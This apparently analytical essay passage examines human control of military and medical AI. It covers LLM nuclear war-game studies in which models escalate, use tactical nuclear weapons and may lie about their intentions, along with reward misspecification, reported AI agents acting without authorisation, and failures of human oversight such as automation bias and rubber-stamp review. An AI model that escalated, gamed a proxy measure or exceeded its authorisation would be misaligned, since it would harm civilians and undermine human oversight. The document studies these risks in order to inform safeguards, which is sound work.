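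According to the American account, Xi and Donald Trump extended the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the Chinese news agency's vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

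On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. A leader with a few minutes to decide may have to choose from options written by a program, and may trust the program more than he should. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for rapid retaliation and to build in automatic "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These measures resemble the policy of waiting that Podvig describes. Slowing the decision down may protect people more than putting a person in charge of a very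 fast one.

AI could also make nuclear forces safer through more routine uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, as long as avoiding catastrophe comes first. A false prediction that a pump will fail only wastes an engineer's time, so the precaution view gives little reason to object to using AI for maintenance.

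### Language models in simulated crises

No government has said it wants a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to launch nuclear weapons. But officials could use one to analyse a crisis or suggest responses, so researchers have tested what these models recommend.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games between invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models changed their decisions when the researchers reworded or repeated a question.

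Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and were free to lie. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell.

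Players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is the best evidence here for the precaution view. It used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline, and in every game with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines might have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

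Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about a nuclear-armed state deciding how far to escalate. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, choosing from a fixed list. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of the escalation answers, but threatening to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

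The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). The difference may not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies.

One study found nuclear use in 95% of games and the other in under 2% of answers, partly because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices between the two players, so an independent 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to it in almost half of the games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design, since Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent that was also escalating.

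Both studies have serious limits as evidence about real crises. Payne's countries were fictional, his victory conditions were artificial, and he ran only 21 games. Jensen and colleagues' models could not ask for more information or consult an ally. Neither study had people play the same games or answer the same questions, so they can't show that the models did worse than humans would. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with humans, but without nuclear options.

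If rival governments took advice from the same model, its tendencies would affect both sides of a crisis. In the studies, a game between two copies of Claude ended in a knockout after 7 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (threatening moves such as alerts). A shared tendency can therefore make a crisis more dangerous or safer. If a model gives different answers to the same question, its copies are less likely to make the same mistake at once, although nobody would want advice on nuclear war to vary by chance.

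### An army that cannot refuse

Some risks remain even if the machine does exactly what its owner wants. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and some do. In 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked.

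A ruler who wants to massacre civilians or seize power normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse, warn the victims or tell a journalist. With an army of machines, he might need only the few people who control the software. The machines' excellent record of hitting the right targets would not protect his victims, because he would be choosing the targets.

Designers could program the machines to reject unlawful orders, as Arkin hopes. The machines might refuse such orders more reliably than frightened young soldiers, most of whom did not act as Thompson did. But anyone who can update the software may be able to remove the restriction, and would have to do it only once. A government could reduce this danger by requiring several independent bodies, such as a court and the legislature, to approve any change. People would then still control the rules the machines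 follow, though not each shot.

Soldiers also disobey for bad reasons. Some join coups against elected governments, and others ignore orders to spare prisoners. An army that always obeyed a lawful government would not commit those crimes. So whether people are safer with an army that can't refuse orders depends on who gives them, and the people who build an army can't know who will command it in thirty years. This reason for human control also applies to police forces, but hardly at all to HealthComp, because a hospital program gives nobody the power to seize a country.

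### A system with the wrong goal

A machine may also pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding measurable results, and the measure may differ from what they want. Suppose a hospital trains HealthComp to maximise the number of patients alive after 30 days. The program might learn to advise against a risky operation that would give a child a much better life, because a paralysed child who survives counts as a success. Its score would be excellent, so the hospital might take years to notice the problem.

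A good average score doesn't protect against this, because it is calculated with the same faulty measure. More capable systems may make the problem worse by finding ways to score well that nobody thought to forbid. In 2026, AI developers reported several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, did things people had not authorised.

Someone who understands the purpose of the work may notice when a high score doesn't serve it. But people chase bad measures too. A surgeon whose hospital publishes death rates may avoid the sickest patients, and an officer under pressure to report enemy deaths may include dead civilians in the count. Such a surgeon usually knows what she was supposed to be doing, and her colleagues can guess her motive, whereas a program's developers may not be able to tell what goal it has learned.

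### When people fail together

The example of the air defence posts makes the crews look more reliable than they are because it assumes that they err independently. The crews share the same training and doctrine. Panic can spread from one crew to the next, and soldiers who would never kill a prisoner on their own initiative may do so on command.

Suppose their shared training makes 800 of the 1,000 crews err together in one situation in 200. This adds only 4 to the expected number of errors, so the crews' average of 20 could easily include it without anyone noticing. The crews would then fail on a large scale in 0.5% of situations, compared with 1% for the program. If engineers reduced the program's flaw to one situation in 500, the program would be both better on average and less likely to fail on a large scale.

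Given this objection, nobody can simply assume that humans are safer in rare disasters. Defenders of human control can reply that human failures are seldom total, as Thompson's intervention shows, and that panic usually spreads more slowly than a software update. Institutions have also had centuries to study obedience and panic, and have developed safeguards such as requiring two people to agree before either can act.

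The reply works better for a long military campaign than for a nuclear alarm. If leaders have only minutes to decide, dissent may come too late. And if they are all looking at the same false information from one computer, their agreement adds little protection. Keeping a human in charge guards against a machine's errors only if the human has some independent way to notice them. Whether people who monitor machines actually notice errors is a separate question.

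### How much testing would be enough

Supporters of the precaution view should be able to say what evidence would change their minds, or the view is only a refusal to trust machines. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 in *n*. So a program that got through 3,000 independent situations without a shared failure would probably have such failures in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

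The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. In the air defence example, a total failure was as bad as a million isolated errors, while independent crews caused 20 errors per situation. The program would do less harm than those crews only if its flaw appeared in fewer than 1 in 50,000 situations. Showing this would take about 150,000 situations without a failure, or 12,500 years at one real situation a month.

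Simulations are much faster, but they include only the situations that people or programs have generated. Random tests are also a poor measure of how the system would perform against an enemy searching for the flaw, so independent experts would need enough time and money to make a serious attempt to deceive it. The results would apply only to the version tested. A major update could introduce a new shared flaw, so some of the testing would have to be repeated.

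Much less evidence is enough if people can limit a failure. A hospital group could introduce HealthComp in a few hospitals first and let doctors take over if its results got worse. It would have to pay to keep those doctors in practice. If HealthComp's results held up for several years across many kinds of patients, and outside researchers checked them on more than one measure of success, the general possibility of an unknown flaw would be a poor reason to accept five times as many failures from doctors.

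Driverless taxis are already close to this position in the conditions where they have been driving. Their crashes mostly happen one at a time, and a company can try an update on a few cars before sending it to the rest. A regulator worried about shared failure could require this kind of staged update and a reliable way to stop the whole fleet, without requiring a human driver in each car.

Nuclear launch is at the other extreme. Nobody can test a launch program on thousands of real nuclear crises, and a single failure could kill millions of people before anyone could correct the program. Human leaders don't have a long test record either, but letting a machine launch would add a new way for a war to start. The better precaution is to give leaders more time to check a warning before they act on it.

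## Whether a human in the loop improves decisions

Governments that promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons expect that person to contribute something, as does anyone who wants human control on any of the four views. On the outcome view, she should reduce wrongful harm, and on the precaution view, she should notice failures that the machine's designers missed. On the dignity view, she should consider whether someone should die, and on the accountability view, she should have enough control to answer for the decision. She does none of this if she approves whatever the machine proposes, and if she overrules it badly, more people may die than if she had not intervened.

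### How often a reviewer can afford to be wrong

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. A human reviewer checks them all and corrects half of the 50 errors, but she also overturns 10% of the right decisions, which adds 95 new errors. With the 25 she missed, there are now 120 errors, up from 50 before her review.

She would help only if she overturned fewer than 25 right answers, or about 2.6% of them. More generally, if the machine is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its right answers, her review improves the results only if

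*a* × *f* < (1 − *a*) × *c*

| Machine's accuracy | Right answers she can overturn if she corrects half the errors | Right answers she can overturn if she corrects every error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

As a machine improves, its human reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers she might wrongly overrule. A reviewer who improved decisions last year may therefore make them worse after the machine is updated, even if she works exactly as before.

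The same problem arises for Dr Jones. He is right 75% of the time and HealthComp 95%, so if their errors are independent, HealthComp will be right in 86% of their disagreements. If he overruled it every time they disagreed, he would usually be wrong, however sensible his doubts seemed. He should overrule it only if something about the case makes the program more likely to be wrong than right, such as knowing that it has used another patient's test results.

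This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the machine picks 1,000 people to attack, 50 of them civilians, and a human reviewer can only veto. With the same rates as before, she spares 25 civilians and lets 95 enemy fighters go. If killing a civilian is ten times as bad as letting a fighter go, she could veto up to 26% of the legitimate targets while sparing the same 25 civilians and still do more good than harm. So a military reviewer can be worth having even if she makes the system less accurate, provided she actually uses her veto.

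### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, where *g* measures a difference in standard deviations, much like *d*) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

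The average conceals two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same AI accuracy and the same type of participant for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
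| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, has no good way to tell when the AI has misjudged one. This is a problem for human oversight, because the usual reason for giving a machine a decision is that it does better than people.

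The overall loss may be slightly exaggerated, because when researchers compare the team with the higher of two measured performances, luck will sometimes have raised the higher one. The result also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23.

Newer studies, however, show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably got through.

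Few of these experiments involved life-and-death decisions. They do show that when a human decides better with AI than without it, this is not evidence that the two together decide better than the AI alone.

### Radiologists who could see the AI's answer

Most experiments have used volunteers, and trained professionals might do better. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers scored every diagnosis against the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

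The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists did move their answers towards the AI's estimates. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to raise her estimate of the chance of disease from 50% to 60%, and the AI, also starting from even odds, gives 60%. If she treats the two estimates as independent, she would raise hers to 69%. But if both are based on the same shadow, the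 AI's estimate adds almost no new information, and she should stay near 60%.

Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that it would be best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Showing a radiologist the AI's answer would rarely be the best option unless training could correct the mistakes.

In a real hospital, doctors have longer to get used to a system, and their behaviour changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

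The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned how reliable the AI was, or it could be automation bias (accepting a machine's output without adequate checking). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which. Patient deaths stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the system, which is mildly reassuring, but a modest change in the number of missed clots could easily fail to show up in death rates. Some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them, so a hospital's promise of "human review" to its patients means very different things depending on who is on duty.

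### When the machine is only guessing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice from a robot. Participants saw eight images flash past, each with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After the robot gave its advice, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that a mistake could kill children.

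The robot's answers were random. They differed from the participants' answers half the time, and when they did, participants changed their answers in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

| | Participants | Accuracy before hearing the robot | Accuracy when the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, in a laboratory | 135 | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Experiment 2, online | 423 | 65.0% | 41.3% |

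The loss over all trials was only about half as large, because people almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed. The robot's random answers still made people's decisions noticeably worse, even though it had told them it could make mistakes.

Participants had little chance of catching its mistakes. They could look at the picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol they needed was gone, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to reproduce real military procedures. It shows how people behave when they are unsure and cannot check, which may be fairly common in war, but it doesn't show that a trained analyst with access to the original intelligence would do the same.

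Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave participants seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

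In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the chance of switching to its answer was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for advisers described as thoroughly tested.

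Military training may explain some of the difference between the cadets and the public, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread, so training is not the only possible explanation.

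Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. Only the finding about wrong advice is very informative.

People may be open to influence on moral questions too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. They heard recordings, which they believed were an AI, give answers that most people would reject. The recordings swayed them more when the answers came with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. With that reasoning, the supposed AI was about as persuasive as six people who all agreed. The study is small, but it suggests that asking for a machine's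 reasons may make reviewers easier to persuade without making them better at spotting bad recommendations.

### Three accidents

Experiments can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, so official accident investigations are a useful supplement. In one well-known case, people trusted a machine that was wrong. In another, they misread a machine that was right, and in a third, they followed another person instead of an automatic warning.

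During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified each aircraft as a missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked its usual communications with other units, so the crew had almost no way to check the computer's classification. They had been trained mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

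The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, so even a very rare fault was likely to cause a tragedy.

The two shootdowns are good evidence that a person's approval adds little if she has a minute to decide and nothing to check. They don't show that the machine would have done better alone, since an automatic battery would presumably have fired too. We also can't infer from them how many false alarms other crews recognised.

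The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is almost the reverse. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the USS *Vincennes* had correctly recorded the airliner climbing on a normal commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one associated it with a military code. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of a possible threat. The missiles killed all 290 people on the plane. Like Arkin, the investigators thought that stress had led the crew to see what they expected.

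Kahn and colleagues describe this as a crew rejecting the ship's correct identification of an airliner. That probably overstates what the system did, because it displayed correct data but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was, and they misread the data. The case is still evidence against the idea that people reliably check machines in a crisis. We can't know from it whether an automatic system would have fired, because that would have depended on its programmed rules. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, so human judgement was not bound to fail.

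The third accident happened over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height. According to the German investigators, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, collision-warning devices on the two planes instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed the device. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, although the co-pilot pointed out that the device was telling them to climb. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

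If both crews had followed the automatic warnings, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The controller was covering two workstations alone during maintenance that had disabled some of his equipment, and he didn't know what the devices had advised. The rules about whom to obey were also incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to blame the collision on prejudice against machines. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the device even if a controller tells them otherwise. They improved safety by telling people when *not* to use their own judgement, an option that discussions of human control often overlook.

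All three cases are famous because many things went wrong at once, so they can't show how often people help or hurt. They do show that neither trusting the machine more nor trusting it less works as a general rule. More distrust might have saved the Tornado, but over Überlingen the passengers needed a crew that trusted the device.

### Approving a list of names

Sometimes a person formally approves each decision but has too little time or information to meaningfully check it. The best-known allegation of this concerns Lavender, the Israeli program that, according to Abraham's sources, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

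Israel historically allowed such assassinations only after thoroughly establishing that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of Abraham's report. Early in the war that began in October 2023, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why someone was listed or look at the underlying intelligence. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source says he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and describes the human role as a "rubber stamp". Another Israeli intelligence officer had told Middle East Eye that reviewing every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

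An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 in an hour. If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, as the sources said, about 18 of those would be mistakes. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone.

The Israeli military (IDF) denies using AI to identify militants. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said its systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack.

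These accounts are partly compatible, since an army's rules can require independent checks while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on them. Abraham's sources were anonymous, but they described their own work, whereas the army described its rules and has an obvious interest in denying the allegation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the evidence suggests more concern with speed than with accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

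Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers spent only seconds checking each name was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that the way Lavender was used reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack. If that is right, the most important human decision was where to set that threshold. According to sources cited by Ynetnews, the army approved the program's wide use after checking a sample of its results. Whoever considered a 10% error rate acceptable had more influence on how many civilians died than an officer checking one name, and should be the first to answer for those deaths.

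An officer who only checks that a target is male does little to satisfy supporters of the dignity view either, because he has hardly considered whether this particular man should die.

Less is publicly known about the American war against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. It reportedly cut the time senior commanders waited for information from hours or days to minutes, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven had needed only 20 people to match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

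According to this account, people still made the decisions, but it doesn't include figures for how long they spent on each target, how many they rejected, or how many attacks were mistakes. Much of the work Maven replaced was probably collecting and sorting information. Doing that faster could give commanders more time to think, or it could let them approve far more targets with the same amount of thought. Which of these happened matters more than whether a human was formally in the loop.

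### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, while the technology and its makers largely avoid it. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, although it had a safety driver who was supposed to take over if necessary. American crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the software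 never correctly predicted her path. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road. Elish's point is about how the blame is shared. A company that pays someone to watch a car drive itself for hours should expect her attention to wander, and should not be able to treat her lapse as the whole explanation. The experiments in which people blamed the driver more than the car when both failed suggest that the public may accept that explanation.

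This is a problem for the accountability view, because a person in the loop fills the responsibility gap only if she could realistically have prevented the harm. If she could not, naming her as the decision-maker only hides the gap. Her presence may even leave the victims worse off, since the people who could have prevented the harm no longer have to explain themselves.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He thinks the policies do harm because they make flawed algorithms seem safe to use and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to front-line staff.

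Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it. This would stop an agency from treating an official's signature as a fix for a bad program. It could also delay a program that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, so the agency should have to publish evidence about the officials' performance too. Green's general conclusion may be a little too pessimistic, since people who are better than the machine at a task do seem to improve its results. But an agency that relies on this should have to show that its own staff are better than the machine.

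### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time. A minute was not enough for the Patriot crew, and 20 seconds would not be enough to investigate a suspected militant. But extra time alone is of little use. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could take as long as they wanted and still followed a robot that gave random advice, because they had nothing to check it against.

Independent information is probably more important. The radiologists' diagnoses improved when they saw the patient's history, and a doctor who examines a patient may notice something that no scan shows. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary can do little more than decide whether it sounds plausible. Some organisations sensibly ask people to record their own opinion before they see the machine's. Participants in both military experiments did this, but many still abandoned correct answers.

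Training seems to work best if people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that teams tended to do better when participants learned the outcomes of their decisions. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The researchers call the evidence on feedback tentative, but it makes sense, because without feedback a reviewer can't learn which explanations to believe. In war, reviewers may not get this feedback, since they may never find out whom an attack killed.

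An organisation can also test its reviewers by secretly adding cases with known answers, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. This would show what share of the machine's errors each reviewer catches and what share of its correct answers she wrongly overturns. Both figures are needed to work out whether she helps.

Reviewers must also be free to reject the machine's recommendations. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said his superiors were always pressing for more targets. If approving a name takes one click and rejecting it means writing a report and annoying a commander, most people will approve. When a reviewer never rejects anything, the machine might be excellent or she might be afraid to say no, and we can't tell which from the number of rejections alone.

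Often the best way to use a reviewer is to show her fewer cases. The machine described earlier, which gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, might be able to flag 100 cases in which its confidence is low and it is right only 70% of the time. If the same reviewer checks only these, she corrects 15 of the 30 errors and spoils 7 of the 70 right answers, so the total rises to 958, whereas checking everything reduced it to 880. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, dividing the work in some way was associated with better results, although the studies can't show that the division caused them. Agarwal and colleagues found that a machine's uncertain estimates made radiologists perform worse, which suggests that the reviewer should sometimes decide without seeing the machine's answer.

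This arrangement fails if the machine is confidently wrong, as the Patriot system was about the Tornado. To guard against that, an organisation would need people who also check a random sample of the confident decisions and have the power to stop the whole system. They could spend days on a single decision because they would be looking for a pattern of failure rather than approving each case. For a weapon, this review might come too late for the first victims, but it could prevent many later mistakes.

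## Human control over autonomous weapons

Nobody can review an autonomous weapon's choice of target before it fires. Governments have argued for more than ten years about whether to ban such weapons, and campaigners for a ban say the public agrees with them. Polls show widespread opposition, but seldom the reasons for it. Better accuracy should reduce that opposition if people expect the weapons to hit the wrong targets, but it should make little difference if they think a machine should never choose whom to kill.

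### What the polls measure

The polling company Ipsos ran some of the best-known polls on autonomous weapons for Human Rights Watch, which wants the weapons banned. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61% of 18,795 people opposed using these weapons in war and 22% supported it. In the United States, 52% were opposed, while in India 50% were in favor and 37% were opposed. Human Rights Watch (2019) presented the poll as a sign that people increasingly expected governments to act.

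Ipsos told respondents that autonomous weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about using them in war. The wording isn't obviously slanted, but the answers don't show why people object. A pacifist, someone who expects the weapons to malfunction, and someone who thinks machines must never kill would all say they oppose them.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that used more specific questions. Starting in late January 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table gives the averages for four of the countries.

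| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
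| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

The last use was the least popular in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's overall support, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

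Jungherr and colleagues also measured opposition on principle by asking how far people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly were no less supportive of the six uses as a group. They gave lower ratings to the system that destroys enemy units by itself, but believing that AI benefits society predicted those ratings about four times as strongly. So people can object to a machine killing on its own without minding if an army uses AI to study satellite images.

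Americans also gave apparently contradictory answers. Their average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7, yet they rated the autonomous system slightly above the middle of the scale. The description may have raised the rating by mentioning a "defense system" and "enemy units" rather than people. Some respondents may have thought that an officer controls the system by switching it on. Others may have agreed with the principle because it sounded right and then not applied it. More than a fifth of the Americans did not rate the system.

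People who thought AI was dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents want their own army to have a dangerous technology because other armies will have it. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were also more supportive, which fits that explanation. But the survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show causation. It also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, where people might answer differently.

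### When the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes

Respondents in that survey did not know how often the autonomous system would hit the wrong target. To find out whether this matters, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to choose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target and one whose computer program picks it. In the scenario, a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. Either drone could mistake civilians for insurgents.

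Groups of participants read different information about that risk. The researchers report the first percentage below, and the other three are rough estimates from their published odds ratios.

| What participants read | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the risks compare | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to misidentify civilians | About 13% |
| The piloted drone is modestly more likely to | About 60% |
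| The piloted drone is much more likely to | About 65% |

When the risks were equal, most participants still wanted the pilot. Fear of errors therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless many of them disbelieved what they had read. But a modest safety advantage for the autonomous weapon was enough to win over nearly half of the sample. Many people seem to want human control only when it doesn't put civilians at greater risk.

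Increasing the advantage persuaded few more people, and about a third still chose the pilot. These people resemble the 28% of Bigman and Gray's participants who kept Dr Jones despite his worse record. Some of them may hold the principle without exceptions.

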